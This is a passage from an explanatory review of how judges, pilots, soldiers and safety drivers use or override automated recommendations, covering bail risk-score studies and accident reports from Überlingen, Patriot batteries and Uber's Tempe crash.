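These counts are enough to estimate how showing the score changed both kinds of error. When the judge could see it, signature bonds followed by a crime were 1.1 percentage points less common. Unnecessary cash bail is harder to measure, because nobody knows which of the people in the bottom row would have committed no crime on a signature bond. But the two groups were formed at random, so the share of all people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both. If that share is 70%, then 17.6% of people faced unnecessary cash bail without the score (70 − 52.4) and 16.9% with it (70 − 53.1). The difference is 0.7 points whatever the true share is.

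The combined rate of the two kinds of error fell by just under 2 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement when they adjusted for facts about each defendant. The judge took some notice of the score, agreeing with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible.

### Grading an algorithm that never decided a case

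The PSA never decided cases alone in Dane County, so the results it would have produced have to be inferred from the cases where it and the judge disagreed. An earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports how often they disagreed when the judge did not see the score. The PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond in 20.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in about 10%.

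Suppose the judge and the PSA agree on 70 of 100 cases. They do equally well on those, whatever the outcomes. In 20 cases, the PSA recommends cash bail but the judge chooses a signature bond, and 6 of these people commit a crime while 14 do not. In the last 10, the PSA recommends a signature bond but the judge imposes cash bail. An unknown number of these people, k, would have committed a crime on a signature bond.

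| Error | Judge | PSA alone | PSA minus judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 10 − k | 14 | Between 4 and 14 more |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 6 | k | Between 6 fewer and 4 more |
| Both kinds | 16 − k | 14 + k | Between 2 fewer and 18 more |

The PSA certainly imposes more unnecessary cash bail than the judge does, even though k is unknown. Whether it is worse overall depends on the weight given to each error. In this example, the judge is sure to be better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts more than 1.5 times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime.

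The real result has the same form, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could narrow the range further because each half of the trial also provides evidence about the other. They found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in how often a signature bond was followed by a crime. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime. At lower ratios the data don't show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The paper's main conclusion is that the algorithm was less accurate, but someone who considers a new crime the worse error can't conclude from this trial that the judge did better.

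Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the complete trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But the share of all defendants who committed new crimes was about the same whether or not the score was available (28% and 27%), and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly.

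Danser and colleagues suggest that the PSA did a poor job of separating risky people from safe ones, and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have stopped them. If bail has little effect, a judge could become more accurate by this measure without preventing many crimes.

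### Overrides by 62 judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. Every judge saw a report with risk scores and a recommendation, which was to detain in about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

Like the dispatcher, a judge may override the algorithm because her values differ from the designers', even if she agrees with every prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct.

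Some of those people were in jail, so the selective-labels problem arises again. Chance largely determined which judge was on duty, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. If a judge released nearly everyone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the misconduct rate among those released should be close to the rate for that whole group. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate in this group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. They repeated this for other score cutoffs until they had a rate to compare with each judge's.

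An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Detention prevented some misconduct, but far less than it could have if the judges had chosen better whom to detain. Out of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, of whom about 13 (15.9%) committed misconduct. If judges had released all 100, an estimated 15 or so (14.7%) would have committed misconduct. The second rate is lower, but it produces more cases because it applies to more people.

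### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This share has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so it could be close to zero or above 20%. But luck doesn't explain all the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

To compare good and bad judges, Angelova and colleagues had to use a looser definition of high skill. They counted a judge as high-skill if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. High-skill judges did not override the algorithm less often than other judges. They were no more experienced, and they did not differ significantly in gender, race or politics. The only significant difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points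 less likely to be in the group.

High-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the original algorithm used. High-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the other information they considered helped. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise. In a survey, high-skill judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while low-skill judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

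Low-skill judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing an unrelated case in which a defendant on release had been charged with a serious violent offence.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | One, in the interim data | 62 |
| Cases | 1,891 | 37,855 |
| Algorithm | The PSA | A tool built and tested on local defendants |
| Other information | Police account, sometimes the lawyers' comments | Mostly the risk report itself |
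| Choice | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or detention |
| Main outcome | New crime | New arrest or missed court date |
| Algorithm's strictness | As its designers set it | Equal to each judge's |
| Cost of errors | Varied from 1:100 to 100:1 | Avoided by fixing the release rate |

The largest difference is probably the algorithm's strictness. The PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of the Dane County cases, while the judge imposed it in a quarter. An algorithm that recommends more cash bail will usually recommend more of it unnecessarily, even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues made their algorithm as lenient as the judge, so their study tests only how well it ranks defendants. The PSA might have done better in a Dane County study that did the same, but Danser and colleagues found that its scores separated people poorly, so it still might not have outperformed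 the judge.

The studies also differed in how many judges took part and in what those judges knew. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, state that only one judge took part in the Dane County study, although Danser and colleagues refer to "Commissioners" in the complete trial. If one judge in ten beats an algorithm, a study of one judge could easily have picked one who does. The Dane County judge also had a police account of each incident. Judges in the city generally decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so they had less information to add to the risk score.

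The choice of outcome probably matters less. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The studies' main results also measure different things. The study that showed or withheld the score tests for augmentation, which means that a judge does better with the machine than alone. All the judges in the city study had the score, so that study can't show whether the score helped them. It tests whether they did better than the machine, which complementarity requires. The score could have helped every judge in the city even if 90% of them still did worse than the algorithm.

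### Recommendations as protection from blame

Both studies treat a judge's decision as a sign of how well she predicts, but she may also be thinking about what will happen to her if the decision goes wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a change in Kentucky that makes it possible to look for this motive. Before June 2011, court officers could tell judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but made no recommendation. A new law then introduced a recommendation of release without money bail, or "lenient bail", for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

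With the recommendation, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, who had no such recommendation. The risk level was already available to judges, so informing them about risk cannot be the only way recommendations affect their decisions.

The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which some judges may have ignored before. To separate the two changes, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The jump in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the jump was smaller before the law only because some judges were not using the levels, then judges were using them in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone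 raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. That is an increase of 30% to 40% from a base of 16%.

Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them too, even though a judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that they are low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if lenient bail led to a crime. Suppose a judge expects 2 units of criticism for setting harsh bail, and 10 if she sets lenient bail and the defendant commits a crime. She will be lenient when the chance of a crime is below 20%. If she can point to an official recommendation, the criticism after a crime might fall to 8 units, and she will be lenient up to 25%. A defendant with a 22% chance now gets lenient bail, although the judge's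 estimate of the risk has not changed. A judge who found the risk hard to assess and copied the recommendation would make the same switch, and an observer might call either switch automation bias.

Training or a clearer display might help a judge who can't work out the risk, but would do little for one who already knows it and fears bad publicity. She needs different consequences, such as protection when a well-judged release ends in a crime. The selective-labels problem makes her incentives lopsided, because the public can see when a released person commits a crime, but not when a jailed person would have committed none.

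Albright's evidence for blame is indirect, mostly the pattern in the data and some anecdotes, such as New York judges saying in court that the law had forced them to release people. The same pattern could arise if judges followed the recommendation because it was part of a law and they took it as the legislature's wish. Departing from it also required a reason, if only a few words, and a busy judge might avoid even that. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the general case, in which a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker. A clearer test would keep the recommendation and the effort of departing from it constant, and vary only whether the public could learn who made the decision.

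The same ambiguity applies to the judges who became harsher after an unrelated violent offence. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid event, which would be a cognitive limit. Albright points out that such an offence may also increase public scrutiny of lenient judges, in which case harshness would protect them. But fear of blame can't be the only explanation, since the city's judges released more than half of the people the algorithm recommended detaining.

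### How a trial can change the judge

A trial can also affect how a judge responds to a score. Raji and Liu point out that the Dane County judge saw the PSA in only half of the cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is available for only half of them, but use it if it were available for everyone.

Suppose that without a score, a judge would be more lenient than the algorithm recommends in 20% of cases. When she sees the score in these cases, the share in which she follows it is 10% plus 0.4 times the share of all cases in which she sees a score. In a trial that shows her the score half the time, she follows it in 30% of the disagreements where she sees it, so seeing the score raises her use of cash bail by 6 percentage points. If the court then showed her the score in every case, she would follow it in 50% of the disagreements, and the effect would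 be 10 points.

A trial that shows half the scores could also overstate their effect, because a judge who can act on only so many warnings may respond less as she sees more of them. Raji and Liu also consider a judge who loses trust as she sees the algorithm make mistakes. They propose giving some judges the score in every case and others in none, which would require many more judges than the Dane County study had.

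Imai and colleagues checked whether the score in one case affected decisions in later ones, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that this check reshuffles the order of the cases but always leaves half of them with a score, so it can't detect a response to the overall share. In their simulations with the Dane County data, changing who saw the scores altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. But they programmed the simulated judges to behave in these ways, so the simulations show how far off a trial's estimate could be without showing that this trial's estimate was wrong.

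Responses can also change after a trial ends. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first received a risk tool, but later relied on it less. The radiologists using a blood-clot detector, by contrast, rejected fewer of its findings by the second year. A few months of data from either group would have given the wrong idea of its later behaviour.

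### Courtrooms compared with laboratories

Field studies include influences that a laboratory can't reproduce, such as a judge's fear of a newspaper story or several years of work with the same tool. They also cover the information judges have in practice and the defendants they meet. But researchers can't check every decision against a correct answer, as the radiology experiment could by comparing each reading with a panel of specialists. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so each study of bail depends on an assumption or leaves a range of possible answers. Even for people who were released, records of new arrests partly reflect where the police were looking.

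Researchers can also learn little from field data about what a judge was thinking. The Kentucky records do not show what the court officer and the judge said to each other on the phone, so Albright had to infer how often they discussed risk levels. In a laboratory experiment, researchers could control what the judge was told.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of the evidence is American, and most of the tools are simple statistical checklists. They could identify only one real-world use of more advanced machine learning to assess the risk of crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A more sophisticated algorithm might not help much with the same records, since the checklist used in the city Angelova and colleagues studied predicted misconduct about as well as such an algorithm.

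A system that could read the whole case file might do better, but these studies did not test one. Ben-Michael and colleagues used Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the Dane County cases, and its decisions imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's. But they gave it only the PSA's inputs, not the police officer's account that the judge had read.

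## Accident reports on operators and automated systems

A judge usually has at least a few minutes for a bail decision, but pilots, soldiers and drivers who share control with a machine sometimes have less than a minute to respond to an emergency. Researchers can't run trials on such emergencies, so much of the evidence comes from official accident investigations. The three cases below involve a crew that overrode a machine's correct advice, soldiers who acted on a machine's wrong classification, and a driver who stopped watching the machine she was supposed to supervise.

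### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. They had been flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both planes also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns a crew of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, advises them to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate, so when one advises a climb, the other advises a descent. The times in the table come from the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

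| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, who then try eleven times to phone Zurich and fail |
| 103 | Last moment when a normal descent would have kept the planes the required distance apart |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
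| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller did not know about the TCAS advice, because the system did not transmit it to the ground. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and a delayed Airbus and a faulty telephone line had taken up most of his attention. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alarm that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

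The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display, but didn't know that TCAS was advising its pilots to descend. A co-pilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that their own TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other plane was on their right, when it was on their left.

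Neither crew could have relied on their eyes to avoid a collision in the dark, with the planes closing at more than 360 metres per second. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either instruction would have worked alone. Both planes had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided. If the Tupolev had climbed, or merely stayed level, the Boeing would have passed hundreds of feet below it. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below the Boeing.

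### A priority rule for pilots

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for this conflict. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. Better guidance already existed in training objectives from 1997, which instructed pilots to follow TCAS if the two conflicted (reproduced in a letter from the United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, 2022).

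The present rule is much clearer. CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance.

A rule of always following the controller would also have prevented this collision, because the Boeing's crew would have stayed level. TCAS is the better choice because it coordinates the two planes and, as FlightGlobal explains, receives faster and more accurate updates than the controller's radar. But much of the benefit of having a rule comes from everyone using the same one. If two crews decide independently, and each follows TCAS 90% of the time and the controller otherwise, they will follow different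 sources in 18% of conflicts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though each crew usually makes the better choice.

Fixing the rule in advance also saves time. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots will respond within five seconds, which is too little time to discuss which source to trust. The people who write the rule can spend months on that question and answer it for every crew, much as the designer of a bounded-optimal program works out in advance how a machine should reason. The rule will occasionally be wrong, but a mistaken climb usually does little harm.

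Pilots have to follow the advisories issued by TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system. Stanislaw Drozdowski and Mateusz Michalski studied radar records covering nine million flight hours for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. In *What's Going On Up There?*, they classified only 38% of advisories as followed. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of pilots and controllers, 34% of advisories led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Some other failures were less serious. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots who had to climb or descend did so too slowly.

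Some crews wrongly believe they may disregard collision-avoidance advice if they can see the other plane, according to EASA, the European aviation regulator. Experience may also mislead them, since people who learn odds from experience tend to underweight rare events. Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews fly the advised manoeuvre, so compliance depends less on how a startled pilot reacts.

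### Why the Tupolev's crew kept descending

Lack of time can't fully explain the Tupolev crew's decision, because the Boeing's captain had just as little. He was alone at the controls while his co-pilot was in the lavatory, yet he began to follow TCAS within about two seconds. The main difference is that he had received only one instruction. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would also have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

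The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, while the Tupolev's had learned about it in a classroom and on a parked plane. The Tupolev's commander may not have known that the other plane would probably receive the opposite advice. Rank also played a part, since he decided without consulting the others and the co-pilot did not press his objection.

Bounded rationality explains why a competent crew under pressure might stick with the first instruction, but not why they were in that position. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other slept. It accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The controller had not read the notices about that night's maintenance, but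 they didn't explain how the work would affect his equipment, so reading them would not have told him that the alarm was off.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and launches missiles at those it classifies as threats. It can fire without a separate human decision for each target in automatic mode, but an operator has to approve the launch in semi-automatic mode.

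On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the error to Patriot's classification criteria and to the Tornado's failure to answer the radio signal that asks friendly aircraft to identify themselves. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado probably did not answer because its equipment had failed without the crew noticing.

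The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They saw a missile symbol coming toward them and had received no friendly reply. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have identified the plane. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The training had covered threats in general, with little on the weapons Iraq was known to have or on recognising false alarms.

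In the second case, on 2 April, a different mistake led Patriot missiles to destroy a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot units had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution since the loss of the Tornado. The military analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system then showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare for an attack. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

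Even a very accurate classifier would have given a high proportion of false alarms in this war. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in its report *Patriot System Performance* (2005). A system that recognised all nine missiles and misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 would have given nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew could reasonably trust every alarm during a mass missile attack, but not when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

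Like the rule to follow TCAS, the rule to "trust the system and fire early" was fixed in advance. It failed because the people who wrote it had prepared for a different kind of war, and because a mistaken launch can kill a friendly crew.

A lack of time explains only part of the Tornado's loss. More time to think would have helped the soldiers little without more information, which they lacked because the army had deployed them without their communications equipment. The broad criteria and the control that let an officer fire by making launchers ready were both design faults. Individual negligence explains very little, since the crew that shot down the Tornado followed their training and procedures.

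The Defense Science Board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the airspace, and more operator control over the Patriot system, which had worked largely automatically. More control may not help without better training. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people can supervise such a system only if they have enough expertise to question it.

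### Changing classifications in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what the car's system recorded.

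| Seconds before impact | System's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
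| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |

The system detected the woman early enough, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object, even though she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

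Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system would check the hazard or the operator would take over, but the system sounded no alarm to prompt her. If the system still could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the board's figures shows that the delay alone did less harm than the changing classifications. When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact, and full braking could have stopped it in about 68 feet. But Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the system could brake. Within those limits, if the car had braked at once, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39 mph. If the system had recognised the danger 2.5 seconds before impact, it could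 have stopped the car in time even within the limits.

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

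### The operator and the company

The operator could have seen the woman clearly 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet away. If the operator had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fully, the car would have needed about 170 feet to stop. But she had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again only one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

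The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records show no interaction around that time.

The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance from supervising a machine that seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and anyone would find it hard to stay alert through so many uneventful trips. Still, limited attention is a weaker excuse here than in the other two accidents, because she put the phone in place before the drive, when she was under no time pressure.

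Uber had also made her job harder by removing the second operator it had earlier used in each car. It could check on operators by watching videos from inside the cars, but rarely did. The board listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The design relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

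The videos might have helped to distinguish individual negligence from a badly designed job. If most operators often looked away, the job would be the larger problem, and replacing one operator would do little good. Her own conduct would explain more if hardly any other operators often looked away. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also made the system retain an object's past movements when its classification changed.

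### Accidents without a denominator

Accident reports can explain how an accident happened in far more detail than a laboratory experiment, but they can't show how often the same behaviour ends safely. At Überlingen, a crew manoeuvred against a TCAS advisory and 71 people died. In the radar study, crews manoeuvred opposite to about a third of advisories, and hardly any such manoeuvre leads to a collision. That doesn't make these manoeuvres safe, since the other crew's response or luck may prevent a disaster.

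Studying only accidents also leaves out the successes of the same systems. Investigators don't write long reports on flights where the crew followed TCAS and landed normally, or on overrides that saved a plane. The Tupolev's crew should have relied on the machine more and the Patriot crews less, but without the successes, three famous accidents can't show whether people trust machines too much or too little on average.

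Hindsight is another problem. A reader who knows that the Boeing was descending can see that the Tupolev should have climbed, but the Tupolev's commander did not know this, and BFU accepts that his decision could have looked right to him at the time. Reconstructing separately what each person could see and hear is one way to limit hindsight. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) does this with a more detailed timeline from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. Such a timeline can't establish what the commander would have done with another ten seconds.

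To find out how often a system fails, researchers need a record that includes uneventful trips. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless cars through June 2026. It found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is much better evidence about overall safety than a single fatal crash, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it counted as comparable.

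A fleet with a low average injury rate can also fail in unusual ways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these failures would not appear in its injury figures. Several cars making the same mistake is a particular concern because cars in a fleet share software, while human drivers' errors are more varied. An average injury rate gives little information about such rare events, so planners use separate risk measures for the worst cases.

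Waymo's record also provides little evidence of how well people supervise machines, because the company has removed the role that failed in Tempe, that of an onboard operator who is supposed to notice a mistake within a second.

### Finding failures at the design stage

Designers could look for some of the problems that investigators find only after an accident. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for this. Designers first draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, and mark every point where one passes information to the other. At each point, they ask how the exchange could fail and trace the causes and consequences through the diagram.

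Some of the questions are about the machine, such as whether a small change in its input could greatly change its output and how it behaves near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. Others are about whether the person uses the output as intended, uses it for something else or ignores it.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented system that recommends the order in which planes should land. If a controller can't understand a recommendation in the time available, she may ignore it and get no benefit from the system, or follow it without understanding it. If this happens repeatedly, she may stop looking at the recommendations, including the good ones. Tracing the failure backward might reveal that small changes in the data keep changing the recommended order, a problem designers could fix before any controller used the system.

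The same questions would have been useful in all three accidents. Asking about stability might have exposed the changing classifications in Tempe, and asking about unusual conditions might have exposed Patriot's broad criteria. A diagram of the Überlingen case would have had no arrow from TCAS to the controller. But matching questions to accidents is easy when the causes are already known. Larwood and colleagues tested the method only on their invented example, so there is no evidence yet of how many real failures it would catch. Their list of possible failures also gives no probabilities, so a design team with limited time would still have to judge which to fix first.
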